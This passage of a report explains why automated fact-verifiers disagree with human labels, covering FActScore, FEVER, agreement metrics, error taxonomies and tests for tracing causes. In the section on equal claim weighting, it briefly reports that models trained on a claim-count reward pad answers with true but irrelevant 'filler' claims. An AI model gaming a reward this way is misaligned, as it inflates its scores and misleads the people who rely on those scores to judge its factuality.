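# Why automated fact-verifiers disagree with human annotators

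## What is compared when a verifier is checked against human labels

An automated fact-verifier is a program that takes a statement, retrieves passages from a reference source such as Wikipedia, and uses a language model to decide whether the passages support the statement. Verifiers are used because language models produce long texts faster than people can check them by hand. To test a verifier, researchers usually run it on statements that people have already labelled and count how often the two verdicts match. If they match on 90% of the statements, the count doesn't show whether the verifier or the people were wrong about the other 10%, or whether each of those statements had a right answer.

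In this report, a *claim* is one statement to be checked. The *verifier* is the whole system, including retrieval, and the *judging model* is the language model at the end of it. The *human label* is the verdict annotators recorded, whether or not it is right. A *disagreement* is a claim on which the verifier's verdict differs from the human label. *Measured accuracy* is the share of claims on which the two match. This may differ from the share the verifier gets right.

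These verdicts are now used to score models, train them and check their citations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asks chatbots 950 seed questions on law, research, medicine and coding, then grades the answers with a judge that searches the web for evidence in several rounds. In training, verifiers can supply the reward, which is the number a model is trained to increase. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls split-retrieve-judge methods the standard for evaluating long answers, but too slow to use directly as a reward. A year later, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used two verifier-based rewards as baselines, one that checks every claim against retrieved evidence and one that checks only whether retrieved documents contradict the answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies verifiers to "deep research" systems, which search the web and write reports with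 references, to find the step at which a system cited a source that does not support the text.

### One sentence, eight claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave this process its most familiar early form. The models in it, InstructGPT and an early ChatGPT, are now several generations old. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) kept the steps but rebuilt the pipeline around open models, partly because the original weights of the LLaMA model had become hard to obtain. The test prompts have also remained in use. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers GPT-5 models and their predecessors, includes results on FActScore prompts.

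Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from the database Wikidata, across twenty categories of fame and nationality. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) to "Tell me a bio of" each person. A sentence in one biography says that the performer Ylona Garcia appeared in various TV shows, including *ASAP* (with the full title in brackets), *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

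The first step is to split the sentence into separate claims, since it can be right about one show and wrong about another. Min and colleagues call these claims atomic facts, and each is meant to carry one piece of information. InstructGPT produced an initial split, which human annotators revised. Across the dataset, the annotators split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The Garcia sentence yields eight atomic facts. Four state that she has appeared in various shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters ASAP stand for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. The other four state that she appeared in each of the two remaining programmes and that each of these is a TV show.

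To check the claim that she has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, the verifier searches only her Wikipedia page, using a query that joins her name to the claim. The page comes from an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia and is split into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The verifier puts the five best-matching passages into a prompt, followed by the claim and the question "True or False?", and the judging model's answer becomes the verdict. If the model's internal probabilities are available, the program compares the probability of "True" with that of "False"; otherwise it looks for either word in the reply. In another variant, the verdict is Supported only if a second method, which scores the claim word by word, also supports the claim.

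For the human labels, Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers and gave them a two-hour qualification test. The annotators saw the biography, with the claims listed under each sentence, beside a working copy of Wikipedia. They had instructions to follow links and search other pages, to read each claim in the context of its original sentence, and not to use outside sources or prior knowledge. So the annotator could consult all of English Wikipedia, while the judging model had five passages from one page. On the Garcia sentence, the annotator marked the first four claims Supported and the two remaining appearances Not-supported. The two claims that those programmes are TV shows got a third label, Irrelevant, because these claims matter only if she appeared in the programmes. The verifier has only two answers, so it cannot return Irrelevant.

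Most of the human labels in Min and colleagues' study come from a single annotator. They gave a tenth of the tasks to two annotators, who agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

Suppose the judging model answers "True" for *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. This is recorded as one disagreement, with the verifier's label as Supported and the human's as Not-supported. The record would be the same if the annotator had overlooked a line in a list of credits, or if the model had mistaken a passage about another programme for evidence about this one.

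The comparison can also take place a level higher. A system's FActScore is the share of supported claims in each biography, averaged over the biographies that it agreed to write:

f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y)

The Garcia sentence would score 4/8 by the human labels. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, as the published totals confirm. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of prompts, Supported claims made up 50.0% of the whole, and 50.0/85.8 gives its score of 58.3%. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The error below 2% that the paper reports for its verifier is the gap between a human score of this kind and an automatic one. This gap is a poor measure of agreement on individual claims. A verifier that wrongly accepts ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others matches the human score exactly, even though it disagrees with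 the human labels on twenty claims.

### Verdicts, and what they are verdicts about

FActScore's two-way scheme simplifies an older one. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, and annotators who did not see the source sentence sorted them into three classes. *Supported* means that the evidence gives strong reason to believe the claim, and *Refuted* means that it gives stronger reason to believe the claim is false. *Not Enough Information* is for claims that nothing in Wikipedia settles. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at 65 datasets from 2022 to early 2025 and found that most still use these three labels, while seventeen use only two and the rest add grades such as "partially supported".

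Refuted and Not Enough Information can be hard to tell apart. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, and many readers would call the claim refuted. Under the guidelines, the correct label was Not Enough Information, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world. A two-way scheme removes this problem by merging both classes into *Not Supported*, the label FActScore's annotators chose both when Wikipedia showed a claim to be wrong and when they could not verify it. Merging the classes can raise measured accuracy but cannot lower it, because verdicts that matched before still match. Accuracies from studies with different schemes are therefore not directly comparable, even if the claims and the judging model are the same.

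Min and colleagues define support relative to a chosen source, so these verdicts are about whether that source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. To see how much the two differ, they drew 30 unsupported claims at random from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare people and searched the whole web for each. Three had support elsewhere. One of these was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. "Not-supported" was still the correct label for that claim. Similarly, a false claim can be correctly labeled as supported if a biography repeats an error in Wikipedia. The question in the judging model's prompt, "True or False?", is therefore a little awkward. A model trained on text that mentions the memoir could correctly answer "True" to that question, even though the task calls for "Not-supported".

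### What the score takes for granted

FActScore rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state openly:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim carries equal weight.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with each other.

The paper uses biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold there "to a reasonable degree". If the first and third held completely, every disagreement would be an error by either the annotator or the verifier, and a careful recheck would show which. They do not hold completely, even for biographies. The paper's own list of cases where two annotators differed includes subjective claims and Wikipedia pages that contradict each other. The percentage of agreement can be calculated whether or not the claims have settled answers, so finding where an assumption failed requires examining the disagreements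 themselves.

The second assumption, that all claims count equally, determines how much each disagreement counts but does not create any. In the Garcia sentence, a dispute over what ASAP stands for counts as much as a dispute over whether she was ever on the show. A model in training can also exploit equal weighting. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that a reward computed mainly from the numbers of supported and total claims rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the prompt. For every method that answers at length, about two fifths of the long answers contained such claims.

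### Accuracy, macro F1 and kappa

Accuracy is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of claims, so it depends on what counts as a match. Thorne and colleagues' first system reached 50.91% on FEVER when only the verdict counted, and 31.87% when a Supported or Refuted verdict also had to come with the right evidence sentences. *Veri-R1* (2025), a verifier trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the three-way scheme and uses the stricter rule in its reward. A Supported or Refuted verdict receives the full reward only if the model has also found all of the *gold evidence*, the passages that annotators recorded as the basis of the label.

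Accuracy has a well-known weakness. If annotators label 85% of claims Supported, a program that answers "Supported" every time scores 85%. Macro F1 guards against this by treating each verdict separately. For one verdict,

F1 = 2 × (claims on which both sides give it) / (times the verifier gives it + times the annotators give it)

and macro F1 is the plain average of these values over all verdicts, however rare. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report this measure for an automatic judge of answers about images, which works from human-written lists of facts instead of retrieved passages. On whether an answer is free of contradictions, the judge reached an F1 of 86.3 for "free" and 70.1 for "not free", hence a macro F1 of 78.2. The average hides the fact that the judge is a good deal weaker on the errors it is there to catch.

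Papers sometimes use the same metric name for different quantities. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that some papers use "macro F1" for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two formulas can give scores as much as 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. He reviewed 42 shared-task overview papers, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. "Micro F1" normally equals accuracy when each claim has exactly one label, but Min and colleagues use "F1-micro" for the F1 of the Not-supported class alone.

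Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement goes beyond chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share that would match if the verifier and the annotators each kept their overall rate of each verdict but assigned verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the verifier and the annotators each label 85% of claims Supported, and their labels agree on 90% of all claims. By chance, both would label 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the claims Supported and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 Not Supported, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The table compares this case with two others.

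| Constructed case, 100 claims | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides answer Supported 85 times; 90 verdicts match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Both sides answer Supported 50 times; 90 verdicts match | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Annotators answer Supported 85 times, the verifier always | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same number of disagreements and differ only in their mix of verdicts. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a sharper contrast between two tables that both have 85% agreement but have kappas of 0.700 and 0.318. They warn that the lower kappa does not indicate worse raters.

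This matters for reading real validations because researchers often choose the mix. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had two annotators label 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quotation offered in its support. The sample contained 30 pairs that the judging model had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. The model matched the first annotator on 64 of the 70 pairs (91.4%, kappa 0.858), and the two annotators also matched each other on 64. On claims that are nearly all fully supported, the same model could show higher accuracy and lower kappa. The sample is also small. If the pairs were independent random draws, a 95% interval around 91.4% would run from roughly 83% to 96%.

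Studies also use different measures of agreement. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), on citation failures in AI search, compares its judge with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 samples for each of five tasks and reports kappas from 0.788 to 0.879. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares several judges with one annotator on 102 claims and reports raw agreement from 80.4% to 90.2%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had 15 researchers assess 80 claims with their citations, and they agreed with the automatic judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the judges because the measures, the mixes of verdicts and the tasks all differ.

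Accuracy, macro F1 and kappa treat the verifier's verdicts and the annotators' verdicts alike, so swapping the two sets doesn't change the score. A verifier that is right on ten claims the annotators got wrong can therefore get the same score as one that is wrong on ten claims the annotators got right. Telling these cases apart requires going back to the claims and the evidence.

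## How a disagreement is traced to a cause

Min and colleagues went back to 30 claims on which their verifier had contradicted the human label. The judging model was ChatGPT, reading five retrieved passages. Of the versions they tried, this one was the best at picking out unsupported claims. They put each of the 30 verdicts into one of five categories (the paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow):

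- No direct evidence in the retrieved passages: 21 verdicts (70%)
- Distracted by other passages: 5 (17%)
- Claim dependent on context: 2 (7%)
- Wrong even with the right passage: 1 (3%)
- Annotation error: 1 (3%)

"Distracted" here means that ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict when it had other passages alongside the correct one, but the right verdict when it had only the correct passage. Telling distraction apart from misreading requires running the model a second time, with only the correct passage.

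With only 30 cases, moving one to another category shifts both shares by 3.3 points. If the 30 were a random draw from all the verifier's errors, the 95% intervals would run from 52% to 83% for missing evidence, from 7% to 34% for distraction, from 2% to 21% for dependence on context, and from about 1% to 17% for each of the two categories with one case. So missing evidence is very probably the most common of the five categories, but the share of errors where the human label is at fault could be anywhere from one in a hundred to one in six. About a fifth of such samples would contain no example of a cause behind 5% of all errors. Even these intervals are optimistic, because the paper does not describe how Min and colleagues chose the 30 or whether a second person checked the coding.

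Better retrieval may not fix all of the 70% of errors in the "no direct evidence" category, because for some of these claims no single passage can settle the verdict. Min and colleagues give the example of an actor who did not appear in a particular film, which a checker can establish only by reading the whole page and finding no mention of it. They also report that most of ChatGPT's errors were acceptances of claims that the annotators had marked Not-supported. When the passages contain no evidence, the correct verdict under the two-way scheme is "Not-supported", so a model that followed the rule would have matched the annotators on these claims without better passages. If the 30 resemble the errors as a whole, at least 16 of them are wrong acceptances. Only nine of the 30 fall outside the "no direct evidence" category, so at least seven of the 16 fall inside it. In those seven, the judging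 model accepted a claim that no retrieved passage directly supported, and retrieval alone is unlikely to explain that.

### Other ways of sorting the errors

Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, built a verifier that can answer from the judging model's own memory and searches the web only when the model is unsure. They examined 135 of its failures by hand, on three sets of claims: 66 from FELM-WK, 45 from FacTool-QA and 24 from BingCheck. These numbers fit the error rates of the version that used GPT-4o-mini, so the 135 are probably all of that version's failures on 559 claims. Xie and colleagues grouped them into four issues and nine types:

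- Dataset issues, 44 cases: 13 were not claims at all (one consisted of the name Elvis Presley), 20 were unclear, ambiguous or subjective, and 11 had a false human label.
- Knowledge issues, 50 cases: 30 involved insufficient or inaccurate outside evidence, 16 a false belief in the model's memory, and 4 needed expert knowledge of a science.
- Reasoning issues, 26 cases: 18 were faulty inferences and 8 were too strict, as when the model treated "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different things.
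- Debatable opinions, 15 cases, among them a claim about how fortune cookies reached San Francisco.

A third of these failures come from the dataset, whereas in Min and colleagues' sample only three of 30 come from the claim or the label. The share is this high largely because of FELM-WK, where dataset issues account for 33 of 66 failures, compared with 8 of 45 in FacTool-QA and 3 of 24 in BingCheck. The same verifier would have had a different overall share with a different mix of claims.

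Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, worked with a longer pipeline that searches Wikipedia, generates 16 candidate verdicts, uses a second model to choose among them, and answers "Uncertain" when its confidence is low. They coded 250 errors under five primary labels: retrieval failure, insufficient or ambiguous evidence, citation error, selection error (the second model chose the wrong candidate), and calibration or abstention error (the confidence threshold was too high or too low). Retrieval failures were the most common, mostly because the search returned passages about someone or something with a similar name. Calibration or abstention errors were the second most common.

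Dixit and Pandey spread their sample of 250 cases across levels of confidence, scores from the second model, human labels and datasets, so that low-confidence errors would not dominate it. This is a sensible way to find many kinds of failure, but a category's share of the sample is not its share of all errors unless the cases are reweighted. The discussion of results mentions another kind of error, in which the generating model goes wrong despite having good evidence, but none of the five categories covers it. There is also no category for a wrong human label, so the scheme treats all 250 cases as system errors.

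Other researchers start by asking which side was right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 344 claims on which at least one language model had contradicted the human label and three other model-based judges had all approved its reasoning. Two of the authors then read the reasoning for each claim and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they counted the human label as mistaken if both judged the reasoning correct, and the case as a model error if both judged it incorrect. They classed all other cases as ambiguous.

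Two of the causes defined for this comparison hardly arise in that audit. Each claim came with its document, so retrieval could not fail. A language model had also screened the collection beforehand, using only the claims, and removed about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable.

The same three-way split covers different cases in other papers. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements into "prediction correct", "label correct" and "uncertain". Its verifier searches for its own evidence, so "label correct" includes retrieval failures as well as misreadings. *DeepFact* (2026) uses "annotation divergence" for any case where a new annotation differs from the original label, which groups clear mistakes with debatable claims.

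The table matches the categories in four of the schemes to a single list of causes. When a category covers more than one cause, its count cannot be split among them.

| Cause | Min and colleagues, 30 errors | Xie and colleagues, 135 errors | Dixit and Pandey, 250 errors | Seo and colleagues, 344 disputed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | No direct evidence: 21 | Part of "insufficient or inaccurate evidence": 30 | Retrieval failure | Cannot arise: document supplied |
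| Evidence mismatch | No category | Part of the same 30 | No category | No category |
| Misreading | Distracted: 5; wrong despite right passage: 1 | Incorrect reasoning: 18 | Selection error | Part of model error: 68 |
| Strictness | No category | Strict reasoning: 8 | No category | Part of the same 68 |
| Incomplete claim | Dependent on context: 2 | Not a claim: 13; part of "unclear, ambiguous or subjective": 20 | Part of "insufficient or ambiguous evidence" | Mostly screened out beforehand |
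| Annotation mistake | Annotation error: 1 | False label: 11 | No category | Mislabelled: 117 |
| Ambiguous claim | No category | Debatable opinion: 15; part of the same 20 | Part of "insufficient or ambiguous evidence" | Ambiguous: 159 |
| Subjective claim | No category | Part of the same 20 | No category | Part of the same 159 |
| None of these | – | False belief in memory: 16; expert knowledge needed: 4 | Citation error; calibration or abstention error | – |

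Some cases could be placed in a different row. The 16 memory errors could count as retrieval failures, because a verifier that trusts its memory and skips the search never receives the deciding evidence. The "debatable opinions" are in the row for ambiguous claims because the fortune cookie example depends on disputed history rather than taste.

A cause may have been present even if its cell is empty, because the coders may have had no category for it. Coders without a category for strictness will put an overly strict verdict in another category or treat it as correct. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, strictness was the largest of three coded categories, ahead of retrieval misses and answers that the software could not parse. None of the four schemes in the table has a category for unparseable answers.

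The choice of categories may partly explain why two studies differ so much in how often they found the human label wrong. Xie and colleagues attributed only one of 69 failures in FacTool-QA and BingCheck to a false label. Cao and colleagues used those two datasets and a third, and sided with the verifier against the label in just over half of the disagreements. The third dataset and the different verifier could account for some of the difference. But Xie and colleagues also had eight other categories to choose from, including "unclear" and "debatable", while Cao and colleagues had only two alternatives to judging the prediction correct.

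### Six tests

Naming a disagreement's cause just from reading the case depends heavily on the coder's judgment. Where possible, changing one thing about the case and seeing whether the disagreement goes away is better. Each of the studies above used some of the following six tests, but none ran all six in order. Checking the raw output before starting is useful because the software in *Peerify* recorded any malformed answer as "Not Determined", a verdict the model never gave.

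1. Can the claim be judged alone? Show someone the claim without its original text and ask whom, what and when it is about. One claim that Seo and colleagues screened out reads "This is not considered overpopulation", and nobody can check that without knowing what "this" is. If something is missing, restore it and run the verifier again. If the verdict now matches the label, the cause was an incomplete claim.

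2. Did both sides see the same evidence? Compare the sources, their dates and the surrounding text. Cao and colleagues cite the claim that Canadians work an average of 1,702 hours per year, which can be right for one year and wrong for another. If the disagreement disappears once both sides use the same version, the cause was an evidence mismatch.

3. Does the verdict change when the judging model gets the gold evidence? Add the gold passages to the ones it already had. A change to the human verdict points to a retrieval failure.

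4. Does the verdict change when the distracting passages are gone? Leave only the gold evidence in the prompt. If the verdict changes now, the model had the deciding passage and misread it in the company of the others, which is the situation that Min and colleagues call distraction.

5. Does the annotator withdraw the label? Show the annotator the evidence again, including anything that the verifier found and the annotator did not. A withdrawal means an annotation mistake.

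6. Do careful judges still split? Give the claim, the evidence and the original instructions to several new people. If they split, the claim is ambiguous, or subjective if no passage could ever settle it. If they all agree with the label, the judging model misread the evidence or applied too strict a standard.

The third test works only if one adds the gold passages and keeps the retrieved ones. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence, which raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The gain is good evidence that something was wrong with the retrieved passages, but it does not show whether needed passages were missing or distracting ones were present, because replacing the evidence fixes both problems.

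Some claims have no gold passage to add. In a peer review, "no ablation is reported" means the paper contains no experiment in which the researchers removed part of their system to see what it contributed. No sentence in the paper will confirm this. The best substitute is to give the model the whole document, as *Peerify* does, though this changes how much the model reads as well as what it reads.

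Removing passages can also lower a model's score. In *Peerify*, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five judging models, scored 86.0% with ten retrieved passages but 81.6% with only the gold passage, perhaps because the neighbouring text helped it interpret the claim. A verdict that stays wrong with the gold passage alone may therefore mean that the model needed the surrounding text.

For the fifth test, the original annotators are often no longer available, so researchers relabel the claims themselves. A different label from a second person is weaker evidence than the original annotator withdrawing theirs. What the second person sees also matters. Seo and colleagues' annotators read the model's reasoning before judging it, and a fluent argument can persuade people of a doubtful verdict. In *DeepFact*, experts relabelled a sample of claims blind. In *AutoVerifier* (2026), which concerns the related task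 of checking answers against a reference answer, the authors saw the verdict but not the reason for it.

The sixth test is the most expensive, and there are cheaper versions for a whole dataset. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, gave the model's instructions to two people who had played no part in creating the reference labels. Their tasks came from education research and used ordered ratings. If these people depart from the reference labels at a rate *h*, and the model at a rate *m*, then the part of the model's error rate that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task itself is

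task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

They calculate this separately for near misses and for larger errors. With a human error rate *h* of 10% and a model error rate *m* of 20%, the task accounts for 6.7 of the model's 20 points. The formula uses only these two rates, so it doesn't reflect whether the people and the model went wrong on the same items. If the rates are equal, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if the people and the model never went wrong on the same item. It can therefore give a rough estimate for a dataset but can't classify individual claims.

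The original annotations may help explain a disagreement over a single claim. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with one human coder at a time and looked at whether the remaining coders had agreed with each other. Agreement between model and human fell sharply on texts the other coders had disagreed about. These were general text-coding tasks without retrieval, but the same check requires no new annotation where a claim already has several labels. Most claims in Min and colleagues' dataset have only one label, so they can't be checked this way.

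### One claim through the tests

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of an invented cellist, Ilse Marek, that includes the claim "Marek was the orchestra's principal cellist in 2004." The annotator and the verifier may check the claim only against her encyclopedia page. The annotator labels it Supported and records one sentence as gold evidence: "Marek led the cello section from 2002 to 2005." The verifier retrieves five passages from the same page and labels the claim Not Supported. None of the passages contains the annotator's sentence, but one says that the orchestra appointed Jonas Reth principal cellist in 2005.

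The claim fails the first test because Marek played in two orchestras and the claim names neither. A coder adds the missing name and reruns the verifier. The verdict is still Not Supported, so the missing name did not cause the disagreement. The second test finds nothing because both sides used the same copy of the page.

For the third test, the coder adds the gold sentence to the five passages. The verdict is again Not Supported, and the model's explanation is that Reth held the post. For the fourth, the coder keeps only the gold sentence, and the verdict changes to Supported.

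The human label still needs checking. When shown the passage about Reth, the annotator stands by Supported because Reth took over only when Marek stepped down. Three new judges read both passages and agree, so the label is sound. The coder records a misreading because the verdict changed at the fourth test.

### When a case has two causes

That answer depends on the order of the tests. If the coder had first removed the passage about Reth from the original five, the verdict would have stayed at Not Supported, because the remaining four contain nothing about who led the cellos in 2004. Adding the gold sentence would then have changed the verdict to Supported, and the coder would have recorded a retrieval failure. The verifier needed both changes, so the recorded cause depends on which one the coder made last.

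In other cases, the bias runs in the opposite direction. For example, an annotator may label a claim Not Supported while the verifier accepts it because of a passage about a different person with the same name. Removing that passage would correct the verdict, and adding a sentence from the right page that contradicts the claim might also correct it. If either repair is enough, the disagreement is attributed to whichever problem is repaired first.

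The order of the tests matters even more if the human label is wrong. Suppose Marek's page also has a passage, which the annotator overlooked, saying that she gave up the post of principal in 2003 and led the section as a deputy after that. The verifier found this passage and correctly answered Not Supported. In the fourth test, the coder removes the passage because it is not part of the gold evidence. The remaining text says only that Marek led the section, so the verifier changes its verdict to Supported. The coder would then record a misreading by the verifier, even though it was the annotator who missed the passage. Running the fifth test first would prevent this, as would checking each passage for relevance before removing it.

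It is practical to leave the human tests until last because a program can do most of the work in the third and fourth tests, while people have to do the fifth and sixth. However, with this order, a coder who stops at the first change of verdict will tend to blame the verifier.

None of the schemes above reports how often a disagreement has more than one cause, because each assigns only one cause to a case. Seo and colleagues describe an example from their ambiguous set in which a reader has to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. They classified it as missing background knowledge and later noticed that it was also ambiguous in context. Their rule for such cases was to choose the primary cause. *AutoVerifier* likewise stores one final category for each of its 80 disagreements. Dixit and Pandey's coders added a secondary label, but it only subdivides the primary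 one. A retrieval failure can be marked "wrong entity", for example, but it cannot also be marked as a selection error.

The alternative is to keep the result of every test. For adding the gold evidence and removing the distracting passages, this takes four runs: neither change, each one alone, and both. Every further change doubles the number, so four changes need 16 runs per claim, or 480 for a sample of 30. Repeating the run with nothing changed is also worthwhile, since a judging model may not give the same verdict twice. The results would show how many cases only one change fixes, how many either of two changes fixes, and how many need both.

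Assigning each error a single cause can give a poor idea of how much fixing that cause would help. In Dixit and Pandey's sample, retrieval failure was the most common label. Yet when they supplied the gold documents, accuracy on FEVER rose only from 84.7% to 86.8%, a net reduction of about one error in seven. Their sampling may explain some of the gap between how common the label was and how little accuracy improved. Many of the verdicts with missing evidence may also have had a second fault later in the pipeline, so they stayed wrong even with the evidence supplied.

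## Retrieval failures

In a retrieval failure, the source available to the verifier contains the deciding evidence, but the judging model does not receive it. This was the most common cause in both hand-coded samples that gave it its own category. In the FActScore sample, 70% of the 30 errors were coded as "no direct evidence". Those counts don't show how many verdicts better retrieval would have corrected.

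Evidence can go missing at two steps. A search ranks the passages in the source against a query and returns a pool of candidates, often a few dozen. A selection step then picks the few that fit in the prompt. Older search methods, such as TF-IDF and BM25, rank passages by the words they share with the query and give more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match texts with few words in common. Hybrid retrieval merges the rankings from both methods, and many systems add a reranker, a second model that scores each candidate against the claim.

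The search step seems to lose far more evidence than the selection step. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the gold evidence for 293 claims through a hybrid system with a reranker. When the system searched full-size collections, they counted 28 wrong verdicts where the search had missed some of the available gold evidence, and three where the selection step had dropped some.

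### Four ways to miss the evidence

Retrieval can fail because of *vocabulary mismatch*, when the claim and the evidence use different words for the same thing. The clearest cases come from ClimateCheck, a dataset of social-media posts about the climate that a verifier must check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues paraphrase one post as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". It shares no words with the abstract that supports it, and the search returned an unrelated one about sea-surface temperature. The problem is smaller in formal language, where a claim might use "inhibits" and the abstract "suppresses". Dense retrieval sometimes solves it. On SciFact, a dataset of expert-written biomedical claims, the top five TF-IDF results contained 22% of the gold documents, while those of a system with dense retrieval contained 73%. On ClimateCheck, no method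 got above 12%.

The search sometimes returns a page about the wrong entity, one with a similar name. For example, if an encyclopedia has pages on both a cellist and a painter named Ilse Marek, a search for "Marek studied in Vienna" could easily return the painter's education when the claim is about the cellist. This was the main type of retrieval failure in the 250 errors that Dixit and Pandey coded. Their system was more confident in its retrieval failures than in any other type of error, as one would expect if the passages match the claim in everything except whom they are about. When Dixit and Pandey tried reranking the results by title and entity, the share of gold evidence among the 24 retrieved passages barely changed (from 83.2% to 83.4%), and accuracy on FEVER fell from 84.7% to 82.0%. This result needs repeating, since several other tables in the same appendix contain values labeled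 as placeholders in their captions. FActScore avoids most of the problem by searching only the page of the person in question.

*Split evidence.* Some claims can't be settled by a single passage. The claim that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average needs two Wikipedia passages, and in the case Usmanova and colleagues describe, the search found only one. Pavlíček and colleagues construct a harder example, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim will probably rank it low. A search for "Alder" would find it easily, but the verifier can't run that search until it has read the passage about Mira's birth.

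Retrieval failures appear to reduce accuracy more when the evidence for a claim is split across documents. On FEVER, the 24 passages that Dixit and Pandey retrieved contained 83% of the gold evidence, and supplying the gold documents added only two points of accuracy. On HoVer, a dataset of claims that need facts from several documents, the search found 53% of the gold documents, and supplying all of them raised accuracy from 61.4% to 73.3%.

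Sometimes the evidence against a claim is that a page doesn't mention something, as in Min and colleagues' example of the actor who was not in a film. A search returns the passages that most resemble the claim, which in this case are about his other films. The judging model can still correctly answer Not Supported under a two-way scheme. But if the human label is Refuted under a three-way scheme, a model with five passages has no sound way to reach that label.

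It is often hard to tell from a wrong verdict whether retrieval failed. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, compared FActScore's verifier with human labels on about 100 claims and found that the two agreed on 77.2%. They suggest that some errors arise because the information is worded differently on Wikipedia or spread over several sentences. In one of their examples, the verifier rejected the claim that Ray Charles worked elements of Latin music into his sound, although his Wikipedia page describes a song that combined "gospel, jazz, blues and Latin music". They did not trace whether that sentence reached the judging model, so the model may have misread it or never received it.

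### Which way the verdict goes wrong

A cautious judging model that lacks the evidence outputs Not Enough Information. This happened with the ice caps post and the Arctic claim, which both had the label Supported. Most of the errors in Dixit and Pandey's sample were also "Uncertain" verdicts. A model that relies on its memory may instead output Supported, which probably explains some of the claims that ChatGPT wrongly accepted in Min and colleagues' study.

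When a search misses the evidence, the passages it returns instead can also mislead the verifier. A page about a namesake can appear to confirm or contradict a claim, and part of the evidence on its own can look like a contradiction. Usmanova and colleagues describe a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a figure of 70% from a different arm of the trial, and the verifier answered Refuted when the label was Supported.

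In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a larger collection led to many more of these decisive verdicts. The 293 claims came from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (claims written to fool verifiers) and AVeriTeC (real claims from the news and social media). A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 judged every claim twice, first against a tiny store that held only gold evidence and then against a full collection. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which use Wikipedia, the number of passages rose from about 50 each to 20.8 million.

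The two Wikipedia datasets included 65 claims labeled Not Enough Information. The verifier matched this label on 49 of them with the tiny stores but on only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Abstaining was easy with the tiny stores, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims. With all of Wikipedia, the model had plenty of related text and usually answered Supported or Refuted. Those verdicts accounted for 48 of the 51 mismatches, and the other three were technical failures. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified the 48 verdicts. Some may be correct, since the search may have found a page that the annotators missed.

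### Gold evidence, retrieved evidence and none

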